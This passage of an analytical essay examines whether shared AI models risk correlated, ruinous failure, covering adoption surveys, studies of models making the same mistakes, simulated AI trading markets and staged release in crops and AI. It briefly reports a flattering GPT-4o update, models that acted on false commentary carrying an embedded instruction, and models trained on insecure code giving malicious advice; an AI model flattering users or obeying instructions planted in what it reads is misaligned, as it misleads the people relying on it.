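Organisations take much longer to change what they do with AI. The McKinsey Global Institute reported in September 2026 that 89% of the organisations it surveyed were using AI in at least one business function, according to The Tribune's *AI growth outpacing infrastructure, organisational change, creating new bottlenecks* (2026). An organisation counts towards that figure even if only one team uses one tool. Only 46% had moved beyond the pilot stage. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter of respondents had redesigned their workflows around AI, and the rest had added AI tools to their existing work.

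Other surveys have found similar results. In a 2026 McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, cited in Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* (2026), 37% reported that AI was contributing to operating profit. Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a PwC survey of workers that found 14% using generative AI every day and 6% using agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A company can therefore give its whole staff access to a model long before much of its work depends on the model's answers.

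### The case that AI spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that this slowness is what matters. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet rather than a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they say they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society.

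*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a technology from its use. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a large language model. Companies then build products on it, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters find uses for the products, such as creating simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and institutions adapt to what the technology makes possible. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and points out that we can't tell from tests of a model whether a product built on it will be useful.

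Each stage runs at its own pace, and a new model speeds up only the first. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis still has to find out where the AI fails, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. BasisPoint Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the essay, notes that diffusion is slowest where safety is critical. Many systems in use still run on decades-old statistical methods.

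Narayanan and Kapoor extended this view in essays in 2026, which they list with their main claims in *At a glance*. In February, with Justin Curl, they argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. In May they asked whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention, and urged readers not to "skip the hard work of AI governance". In June they argued that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't. Lee Vinsel goes further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the published version of a talk to historians, where he calls the way people are adopting generative AI so normal that it is boring.

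If they are right, the ruin argument loses some of its force. Arpitrage, in *7. AI*, reads the essay as claiming that obstacles to adoption limit AI's harm as well as its benefit. Slow institutions would then work like the oceans and deserts that, in the crop argument, stop a new plant from spreading. A bad model would fail in a few pilot projects, and other organisations would hear about it before building anything important on it.

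The Irish Times columnist believes that generative AI became a normal part of life faster than any other notable technology in living memory, and Vinsel believes that people are adopting it in an ordinary way. They can both be right, because a person can start using AI in a minute but dependence on it takes years to build. The columnist is counting people who have started using it, while Narayanan and Kapoor are asking how much depends on it.

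### The speed that the ruin argument needs

Premise 1 depends on how quickly a provider replaces a model. Adoption is slow, as the premise's opponents say, but the version inside a product can change quickly once people are using it. The corn epidemic of 1970 followed a similar course. Farmers adopted the vulnerable corn gradually over years, and the blight then spread in a single season. The gradual adoption created the exposure and gave no protection once the blight arrived. With AI, people and firms come to rely on a product over several years, and any fault in the next version then reaches everyone who relies on it.

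Slow institutions can make their own testing less useful. The McKinsey report estimates that the complexity of the tasks AI can reliably perform has doubled roughly every four months since 2023. At that rate, by the time an organisation finishes a careful year-long trial, the newest models will be able to handle tasks eight times as complex as when the trial began. Unless the organisation keeps using the model it tested, it will be running one it knows much less about.

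Providers can also shorten the slow stages by adding new abilities to products that organisations already have. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal agents called dots, which are always on and act without waiting for a request. By December, as Mediasat reports, dots were available to Plus subscribers around the world and on by default for organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise, so these organisations get them unless they decide to turn them off. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that an organisation can have an agent available without trusting it with anything important, and dots still need the user to confirm each payment.

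Careful institutions can choose when to adopt a new version. A bank that builds its own software on a named model can test the next version on a small part of its work while the old one handles the rest, which restores something close to a local trial. To do this, the bank needs people who can run the tests, and the provider has to keep the old version available and unchanged, which providers do only for a time. Someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone can't run such a test or stay on the old version. Premise 1 is therefore strong for ordinary users of a hosted model's default version, and weaker for institutions that choose when to switch. It is weaker still for open-weight models, because each user decides whether to download a new version.

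The slow-diffusion view bears more directly on premise 3. If few hospitals, banks or power companies have built their work around AI, a fault that reaches every user in a week may still do limited damage, since most users can ignore a bad answer or look elsewhere. This protection weakens as firms move from testing AI to redesigning their work around it. In July 2026 Narayanan himself, writing with Akash Kapur, warned that businesses risk becoming locked in to their AI suppliers, which would make it harder to look elsewhere.

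"Everyone" in premise 1 also has to mean everyone in a particular system. OpenAI can switch all of ChatGPT's users to a new model within days, but about six people in seven don't use ChatGPT in a given week, and those who do may be using several different models. The risk of ruin depends on the model's share of a system that would have to keep working if the model failed, such as a country's hospitals or payment networks. In American corn, the share for a single trait was 85–90%. Global user counts don't give the equivalent figure for AI, which could vary widely between industries.

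## Whether identical copies fail together, and when that amounts to ruin

Suppose 1,000 institutions, such as hospitals or banks, each have a 1% chance of failing in any year. If their failures are independent, about 10 fail in an average year, with a standard deviation of about 3, so most years have between 7 and 13 failures. The chance of 30 or more in one year is less than one in a million. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 rely on one AI system, which has a 1% chance each year of developing a fault that stops them all. The average is still 10 failures a year, but only because all 1,000 institutions fail together once every 100 years on average, with no failures in the other years.

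Premise 2 of the ruin argument is that copies of a model version fail in this second way, called correlated failure. Premise 3 is that failing together can become ruin. A more reliable shared system can make the danger harder to see. If the yearly chance of the shared fault falls to 0.1%, the average drops to one failure a year, a tenth of what the separate systems produced. But if the risk stays at 0.1% a year, there is still about a 9.5% chance that everybody fails in the same year at least once in a century.

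The example assumes that one fault disables every user. Real copies of a model receive different questions and instructions, so a fault in calculating drug doses may never affect a law firm. Researchers would have to measure how closely real models resemble the example.

### Monoculture without a breakdown

Computer scientists borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming to describe many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. They mostly worried about sudden shocks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock.

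In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the best candidate left on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm to hire always gets the algorithm's second choice, but if they judge separately, it often gets its own first choice, because the other firm preferred someone else. Under fairly general conditions, at some level of accuracy each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

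Slightly worse hiring is far less serious than ruin, but the result explains how a monoculture can form even when everyone has good reasons for their choices, as American farmers did when they bought corn with Texas cytoplasm.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common objection that a shared hiring algorithm shuts more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, 10 candidates go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. They add that a single algorithm may be easier to check for discrimination. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also studies a hiring market. It sets an upper limit on how much value that market can lose and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to the market's overall welfare. Both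 arguments are reasonable for hiring, where the number of jobs limits the damage, but nothing similar limits how many hospitals a shared fault can reach.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Premise 2 is almost certainly true for copies of one model when they face the same question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at unknown quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together.

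Answers from different models did better, but their errors still had a correlation of 0.59. For N answers with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 30 answers and a correlation of 0.59, this comes to about 1.65. The figure would stay below 2 no matter how many such models someone consulted.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks for shared mistakes across many more models, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the study compared each pair only on questions that both got wrong. In the first set, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set,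 where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

The random baseline exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because people and models alike find some wrong answers more tempting than others. But Kim and colleagues also found that mistakes were more similar among models from the same company, and among more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that pattern continues, competition to build the best model will make the leading models' remaining mistakes more alike.

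Several smaller studies also found correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote did not always select the correct answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three leading developers made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

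In other studies, models from different developers also share many mistakes, but the amount varies greatly with the task and the pair of models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge the quality of other models' answers. Leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as two versions of Google's Gemini, but a leading model and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. Most leading models followed almost the same pattern of deviations, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), seven models labelled descriptions of rituals and other customs, and they agreed with one another less than human coders did.

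Some of the similarity may also come from the questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hardest questions in an exam. When they allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the correlation between models disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they found that this correction can hide a blind spot shared by all the models, because a question counts as hard when many models fail it. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed alone, and the similarity appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They concluded that some monoculture exists in the larger collection of mostly open-weight models, but they couldn't tell whether it exists in the other collection.

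This dispute matters less to the ruin argument than to the study of how models work. If every available model misses the same dangerous drug interaction, patients in every hospital face the same risk, whether the models miss it because it is hard or because they learned from the same material. The reason does affect the remedy, since switching to a model trained differently may help if shared training caused the error, but won't help if the question is too hard for all of them.

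### Similar answers and the loss of variety

Many requests have no single right answer, and for these the concern is that models may offer everyone the same few ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They collected 50 answers per request from each model and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

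Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two answers to the same request typically have a similarity score of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. In Jiang and colleagues' study, about 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a setting meant to increase variety, so the excess over this baseline is real but smaller than it first appeared.

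Schaeffer and colleagues also retested the best-known example, in which models write a metaphor about time. About 80% of 750 answers from 15 newer models compared time to a river. People have made that comparison since the ancient Greeks, so the models may be reflecting human habit. Asking for something less obvious lowered the share of answers giving the most common idea from 48% to about 35% across twelve topics, excluding answers that were hard to classify. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists, because neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

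Two other studies did include people. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different models that had to pick an answer on a topic chose the same one 37% of the time, compared with 14% for pairs of people. In Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), some writers received story ideas from a language model and others wrote without them. The 600 people who rated the 293 stories found those with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories with AI ideas were also more like one another than the stories people wrote alone.

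Each writer gains by using the model, while readers as a group get less variety. The University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* adds that writers who learn that AI improves their ratings have a reason to use it more, which could reduce variety further. Kleinberg and Raghavan described the same incentive for firms. The experiment measured only one round of short-story writing, so it can't show whether variety would return if people stopped using the model. A narrower range of stories is a loss, but a culture can recover from it as long as some people keep writing differently.

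### Shared models in a market

Financial markets are a useful test of premise 3, because traders react to one another and one trader's mistake changes the price everyone else sees. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They set aside the part of each model's trading that responded sensibly to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and found that the rest was correlated across models, more strongly between more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same provider made no significant difference.

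They then explain why adding more traders doesn't remove the problem. If σ² is the variance of one trader's remaining behaviour and ρ is the average correlation between traders, the variance of the average across N traders is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. With the seven models, the second part was about half of a single model's variance, so adding more similar models, however many, would still leave about half of that variance.

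Ross and colleagues next simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, prices followed the true value more closely as their share rose, because the AI traders acted alike and were right. The researchers then showed every AI trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. This time, prices moved further from the true value as the AI share rose, and when AI did all the trading, the average error reached five to seven times its baseline level. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models tested, traded in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

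The test was severe because the commentary included an instruction to act on the lower value. Each simulated market also contained copies of only one model. The result still shows that correlation makes a system better or worse depending on whether the shared belief is true. This makes the danger hard to detect from performance, because the same market would have looked unusually healthy until the false information arrived. But wrong prices are not ruin, because a real market can suspend trading and prices can recover.

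*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much money a firm would need to set aside to cover the recoverable losses of its AI agents in all but the worst 1% of outcomes. A firm with one agent would need $2,245. With 256 independent agents, it would need only $153 for each, because they rarely go wrong together. The firm gets little of this saving if its agents share a source of error. These results come from calculations and simulations, and no one has yet observed a real market fail because its traders shared an AI model.

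### What would make a shared fault unrecoverable

Measurements of correlation can't show how likely everything is to fail together. The 1,000 institutions from before could be arranged in two new ways. In the first, ten AI systems serve 100 institutions each, and each system has a separate 1% chance per year of failing along with all its users. In the second, each institution has a separate yearly risk of about 0.9%, plus a 0.1% yearly risk of a shared fault that stops all 1,000.

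| | Ten separate systems | Separate risks plus a rare shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 31 | about 31 |
| Average correlation between institutions | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail in a year | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 1,000 |

A researcher who measured only how often pairs of institutions failed together could not tell the two arrangements apart. Ruin depends on the last row, and ordinary test questions provide very little evidence about it.

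Even a year in which all 1,000 institutions fail need not be ruin. Suppose the institutions are hospitals, and each can take 20% more patients than usual. The working hospitals can then cover for the others as long as no more than about one in six fails. Independent failures would never get near that limit, but a shared fault would exceed it immediately. The outcome then depends on how long the hospitals can manage without the model. If staff can work from paper records for a week and the provider fixes the model in a day, the disruption is severe but brief. If nobody can work without the model, or it has already given thousands of patients the wrong dose, the fix comes too late for many patients.

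To amount to ruin, the harm must also spread far enough. If a fault harms only the model's users, everyone else can still help, just as growers in the north and west still had corn to harvest in 1970. Connections between systems can spread the harm further. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a power cut that brings down the internet, which then causes more power cuts. They warn that a similar loop could form if AI controlled the water supply that cools the data centres where AI runs. The failure would then also disable the tool people were using to respond to it. They expect AI in closed or loosely connected settings to pose less severe risks, so how institutions connect a model to other systems matters as much as how many people use it.

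People can recover from a widespread failure if they have something else to use, as corn growers did after the 1970 blight. For AI, the equivalents are older software, models that fail differently and people who can still do the work. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical study of finance, argues that dependence on AI can become irreversible. Traders who hold similar investments can reduce their shared risk by selling them. But if people have lost the ability to judge for themselves, making the models less similar doesn't restore it. The study derives this from its assumptions about how skills decline, so it explains how irreversible harm could happen but doesn't show that it has.

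Alternatives can also disappear because nobody tries them. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture. In one of their simulations, people repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always take the one that has done better so far. If the better option has a few unlucky results early on, people who share all their information abandon it together. When people are split into separate groups, some groups see different results and keep using it, so they identify the better option more often. The case for bottom-up tinkering is similar, since many separate trials keep alternatives available that people would have discarded if they had all relied on one shared judgement. The advantage shrinks if even a few people ignore the shared advice or enjoy taking risks.

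Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people to compare with the models' answers, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. This is a small example of a disappearing alternative. If this becomes common, researchers will have less independent human writing for comparison, and will find it harder to tell how far AI has narrowed human writing.

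Finally, some harm is done before anyone can react, and it can't always be undone the way a bank can often reverse a mistaken payment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* calculates that being able to undo an agent's actions reduces the losses from recoverable mistakes, but that only reviewing and blocking actions beforehand lowers the chance of an irreversible one, such as a death in medical care. The flattering GPT-4o update and Grok's antisemitic posts both reached many people at once, and each company removed the cause within days. That limited the harm because most of it built up through continued use. A rollback could not have undone permanent harm from a fault that acted only once.

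So premise 3 holds only if a shared fault reaches most of a system that people can't do without, and the damage is permanent or the means of repair are gone. No measured failure of a language model has met these conditions. A narrower system, such as one country's payment network, could meet them well before humanity as a whole did, but Taleb and colleagues meant their rejection of cost-benefit analysis for risks to humanity as a whole.

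### Whether competition, varied use and human checks are barriers

The main reply to premise 3 is that AI already has the kind of barriers Taleb and colleagues recommend. Several developers compete, people use models for different purposes, and in many settings a person checks the result. The studies of shared mistakes test the first barrier, having several developers.

Having competing developers limits the spread of some faults. A fault introduced by one company's update or instructions normally affects only that company's users. For example, people who used other companies' models did not receive OpenAI's flattering update. But a fault that comes from widely used training data or methods can appear in every company's model, and this is the kind of fault that studies of shared mistakes detect. Kolt and colleagues add that an attack method that works on one model can also work on others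 with a similar design.

Choosing a model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee independence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the researchers expected a checking model from a different family to make different mistakes from the first, but it didn't. Google's Gemma and a large version of Alibaba's Qwen made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The test covered only a few models, but its practical advice is sound. An institution that wants a real backup has to compare the two models' mistakes on its own work.

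Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to preserve some variety, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom everyone else's algorithm overlooks. This works when the shared mistake costs money now and a rival can see it, but less well when the fault is hidden. Before 1970, a seed company that avoided Texas cytoplasm had to pay for removing tassels and got no benefit until the blight came. A bank that keeps a second, less capable model ready also pays for it every year and may never benefit.

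When people use a model for different purposes, fewer of them meet a particular fault at the same time. A mistake about Colombian law won't harm a farmer who asks about irrigation. Varied use protects less against faults in a model's general behaviour, such as flattery, which can affect a medical question and a business plan alike. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that wrote insecure code also gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Varied use also does little to protect an institution like a payment network, where thousands of firms use a model for the same task.

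Human checks offer the most independence, because people's mistakes come from a different source. Replacing the person with a second model loses much of that independence. Kim and colleagues found that models judging other models' answers overrated those less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. People can also lose independence if they see the model's suggestion first. In Doshi and Hauser's study, writers were free to ignore the AI's ideas, but their stories still became more alike. A hospital that wants doctors to catch a model's mistakes may therefore need them to record their own judgement on some cases before they see the model's answer.

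## What staged release is, in crops and in AI

Staged release is the most direct reply to premise 1 of the ruin argument, that a new version reaches most people before its faults show. Suppose a provider plans to switch all its users to a new version within five days. If it instead starts by giving the version to 1% of them for two weeks, a fault that takes a week to show will reach 1% of users rather than all, provided somebody notices it and the provider stops the release.

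A release counts as staged only if the developer limits the early steps and leaves enough time between steps to look for harm. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update gradually, over two days, but recognised only afterwards that it had made the model too flattering. Steps that close together spread the load on a provider's computers, but the provider learns little from them.

A staged release may also have a gate, a test that the developer states in advance and must pass before widening access. Without a gate, the developer can still learn from a stage but has not committed to acting on what it learns.

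### What developers hold back

Some developers first release a weaker version of a model that anyone may use. The early users need not differ from the later ones, even though the model is different. This stage can show what people try to do with such a model and whether defences against it, such as software that detects machine-written text, work. It can't directly test an ability that only the stronger version has.

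A developer can also release the full model with fewer features. It might offer a chat window before adding web browsing, or let the model draft emails before letting it send them. The developer can then learn how the model behaves in conversation, but much less about what it will do with tools, so the developer has to ask again whether the model is safe with each added feature.

Another option is to start with vetted users, whom the developer approves for their skill and trustworthiness. Unlike most of the public, they know the subject, have a reason to report faults, and would lose something by misusing the model. Their experience can show whether the model is useful for the intended work and what experts can get it to do. It is poor evidence of how the model would affect a lonely person who talks to it every night, or of what a criminal who would never have passed the vetting would do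 with it.

Finally, a provider can give the new version to a small random share of its users and compare them with those who keep the old version. Because the selection is random, the two groups should be similar, so the provider can measure how often something goes wrong in ordinary use and whether the new version made it more common. Volunteers or paying subscribers would not represent all users in this way. Even a small share can include many people, since 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is 12 million.

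Releasing to a random share of users is the only one of these methods that gives the finished model to the same mix of people who will eventually use it, so it is the best of them for finding accidents. It is a bad choice for guarding against deliberate misuse, because random selection is as likely to pick an attacker as anyone else. A developer worried about attackers has a reason to start with vetted users, even though it will learn less about everybody else.

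### The step-by-step rule for engineered crops

Engineered crops had a rule of this sort long before AI models did. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) sets out a "step by step" principle, under which developers of engineered organisms should gradually reduce containment and increase the scale of release. Each step has a gate, in the sense used above, because developers should proceed only if their evaluation of the earlier steps' effects on human health and the environment shows that they can. The preamble adds that no engineered organism intended for release should be considered for sale without satisfactory field testing in ecosystems that its use could affect.

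The sequence starts with contained use, in a laboratory or closed greenhouse where barriers limit the plant's contact with people and the environment. Before a field trial, the developer must send the national authority a risk assessment and plans for monitoring and emergencies. The authority has 90 days to respond, not counting time waiting for further information or consulting the public, and the developer can't start the trial without written consent. If new information about risks emerges during the trial, the authority can suspend or end it. Afterwards, the developer must report what the trial showed about risks to health or the environment.

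Commercial planting needs a separate application, which must include the results of earlier trials and a plan for monitoring the crop once it is on sale. Other member states can raise objections. Consent lasts at most ten years, after which the developer must apply to renew it.

The gates are weaker in law than they sound. Von Kries and Winter (2011), in *Legal implications of the step-by-step principle*, point out that the step-by-step rule is in the directive's preamble, not its working articles. It therefore guides how authorities read the other requirements and is not a separate condition of approval, although Austria made it one in national law. Authorities also cannot require a test solely to inform the next step, but they can refuse that step if the information is missing when the developer applies for it.

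Two of von Kries and Winter's conclusions would matter for AI as well, though they don't discuss it. A developer may not skip a test because nobody noticed any harm at an earlier stage, unless that stage tested for the harm in question. A developer also may not use the excuse that the science needed to check a risk does not exist yet, because in that case the authority has to refuse. But when the two lawyers examined applications, they found that in practice developers often asked to skip tests by citing studies that did not meet the conditions for doing so, such as the condition that the study used the same engineered organism.

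The United States and China had versions of the same sequence. American guidance from 1986 advised developers to move, where appropriate, from the laboratory to the growth chamber and greenhouse, then to limited field tests and finally to large ones, but it did not bind individual approvals. A Chinese regulation from 2001 generally requires field tests of three sizes, with a report on each before the next, but von Kries and Winter find its standard for approval vague. Brazil's general law on gene technology, from 2005, contains no principle of testing in stages.

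### What the 2014 paper objected to

Taleb and colleagues never mention this sequence in the 2014 crop paper. They write that nobody tests the ecological effects of modified organisms empirically before releasing them into the wild. If "releasing" means commercial planting, that was wrong about European rules, under which field testing comes first. If it includes the field trial, which also counts as a deliberate release under the directive, the statement is nearly a truism, because nobody can fully test how a plant behaves outdoors without planting it there.

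So they either thought the stages insufficient or objected to what came after them. The text more directly supports the first reading. They doubt that controlled tests can reproduce the conditions of real use, and they call the testing of engineered crops very limited. They also complain that nobody tests the resulting foods on people before sale, and no field trial, however long, would include such tests.

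They go further when they compare engineered crops with nuclear power. They would allow nuclear power on a small scale, but they argue that engineered crops present systemic risks "even in small amounts". On this view, a field trial may not be a local test, because the plants can cross with wild relatives at the edge of the plot. European lawmakers accepted part of this argument. Their preamble acknowledges that organisms released in small amounts for an experiment may reproduce and cross national borders, and that the effects may be irreversible.

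The other reading has some support too. Taleb and colleagues object partly because engineered varieties, unlike natural ones, can spread widely before selection has removed the bad ones. The European rule makes release gradual only until a crop is approved. After that, under the directive as adopted in 2001, a member state could restrict the sale of a properly approved crop only through a procedure for newly discovered risks. How fast the crop spread then depended largely on demand, as it had with American soybeans.

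The two objections call for different responses from an AI developer. A longer preview of the same kind won't help much if the problem is that early stages are too small and artificial. If the problem is the jump that follows, the developer can add steps between the preview and the full release, going from 1% of users to 5% and then to 20%. Taleb and colleagues' approval of software that changes through small, well-tested steps suggests that they would accept gradual growth where the early steps can be contained. Containment is easier with hosted models, which their providers can withdraw, than with crops or open-weight models.

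### From GPT-2's four sizes to approved users

OpenAI used the term "staged release" in 2019 for GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company published the smallest of the model's four sizes in February and withheld the others because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the following nine months.

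| Release in 2019 | Parameters (weights) | Increase over the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times |
| November | about 1.5 billion | 1.9 times |

OpenAI reasoned that models tend to write more coherently as they get bigger, so findings from a small model could inform decisions about the next one. In May it also published text samples from all four sizes, to help others train people and software to recognise machine-written text.

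The public saw the weaker versions first, but vetted users could study the stronger ones. OpenAI signed agreements with four research institutions, giving them the model itself or a secure way to generate text with the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people and found diminishing returns from the larger models. Results like this make a weaker-first release informative, because they suggest that the large model would not surprise people who had studied the small one.

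OpenAI also watched public forums where people organise abuse and disinformation. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, most of them with little technical understanding, but no direct misuse. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that this method would miss the most capable groups, such as those working for governments, because they are much harder to observe.

OpenAI gave several reasons for publishing the two largest versions of GPT-2, including minimal evidence of misuse, the model's benefits and what it had learned from its partners. It described a judgement informed by evidence, without a threshold set beforehand, though it did say that cases of real misuse would affect the timing of later releases. GPT-2 therefore had stages and a serious search for harm between them, but no gate in the strict sense. OpenAI also could not have undone any step, because it published the weights each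 time, and by then others had built similar models.

With GPT-3, OpenAI decided who could use the model, rather than how strong a model to publish. It kept GPT-3 on its own computers, where it could monitor what people did with the model and cut off those who broke the rules. According to GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, companies needed OpenAI's approval before they could put GPT-3 into their products, and the rules banned some uses, such as targeted political advertising.

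### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic used the same power much more restrictively in 2026. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

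Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available. The first users were its launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many of the partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement. They were to use it to find and fix flaws, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it learned.

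Anthropic first widened access eight weeks later, on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Many were in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access, which checked whether users could be trusted with the model but did not test the model itself.

Anthropic did set itself a condition for general release. It wanted "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and said it had not built them yet and knew of no other developer that had. This resembles von Kries and Winter's rule that missing science is a reason to refuse a step. But Anthropic set no measurable standard, such as the share of attacks the safeguards must block, so an outsider could not check whether the condition had been met.

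According to mythos.one, an unofficial website, Claude Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June, a week after that announcement, while a sister model, Mythos 5, stayed restricted. Fable 5 also passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to the site. If that is right, the public got access to a model of this family nine weeks after the first announcement, and part of the safeguard was to withhold the newest model's answers on dangerous subjects. This is a release with fewer features for the public and more for vetted users. The US government later issued an export control directive to suspend all access to both models, so the developer's decision was not final.

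Anthropic had also planned to try new safeguards on a weaker model first. In April it said it would introduce them with an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk than Mythos Preview, and refine them there. This follows the logic of a local test, because a failure would do less damage there. But attackers may try harder to get past a safeguard once it protects a more powerful model.

By October the restrictions looked less like a stage. On October 6, Anthropic launched three tiers of access for security professionals who pass its checks. All three include its most capable models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with less blocking of cyber requests, and Anthropic will add future models. Nothing in this arrangement implies that everyone will eventually get the same access. It is a standing division between vetted users and the public rather than a trial before general use,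 so it can keep a dangerous ability away from most people indefinitely.

The Mythos stage was also meant to give defenders time to repair their software before many other companies had similar models, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. The agricultural equivalent would be to breed resistant corn before a new fungus arrives. A field trial is instead supposed to reveal whether the plant is harmful, whereas Anthropic already believed that its model could do great harm in the wrong hands. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and the slow part had become checking, reporting and fixing them. OpenAI had a milder version of this aim for GPT-2, when it hoped that the delay would give the public time to become more sceptical of what they read.

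To serve that purpose, Anthropic had to choose partners whose software matters to a great many people. It estimates that, for most of the June partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people. Many Glasswing partners also use Mythos to write repairs for their code. If a repair contained a subtle mistake that the partner's checks missed, an ordinary software update could spread it to people who had never used the model. Some 200 organisations are a tiny share of AI users, but they maintain a large share of the systems everyone relies on. So a small early group does not automatically meet the condition that a local test should involve only a small part of the system.

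### What the EU Code asks of AI developers

Europe's closest counterpart to the crop rule is its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) states that developers can show compliance in other ways and that enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

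The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists staged access as one of eight examples of safety measures. It suggests limiting access to vetted users, keeping the weights private at first, and "gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring". Post-market monitoring means watching how the model behaves once it is on the market. Developers who sign the Code must choose appropriate safety measures, but they don't have to include staged access.

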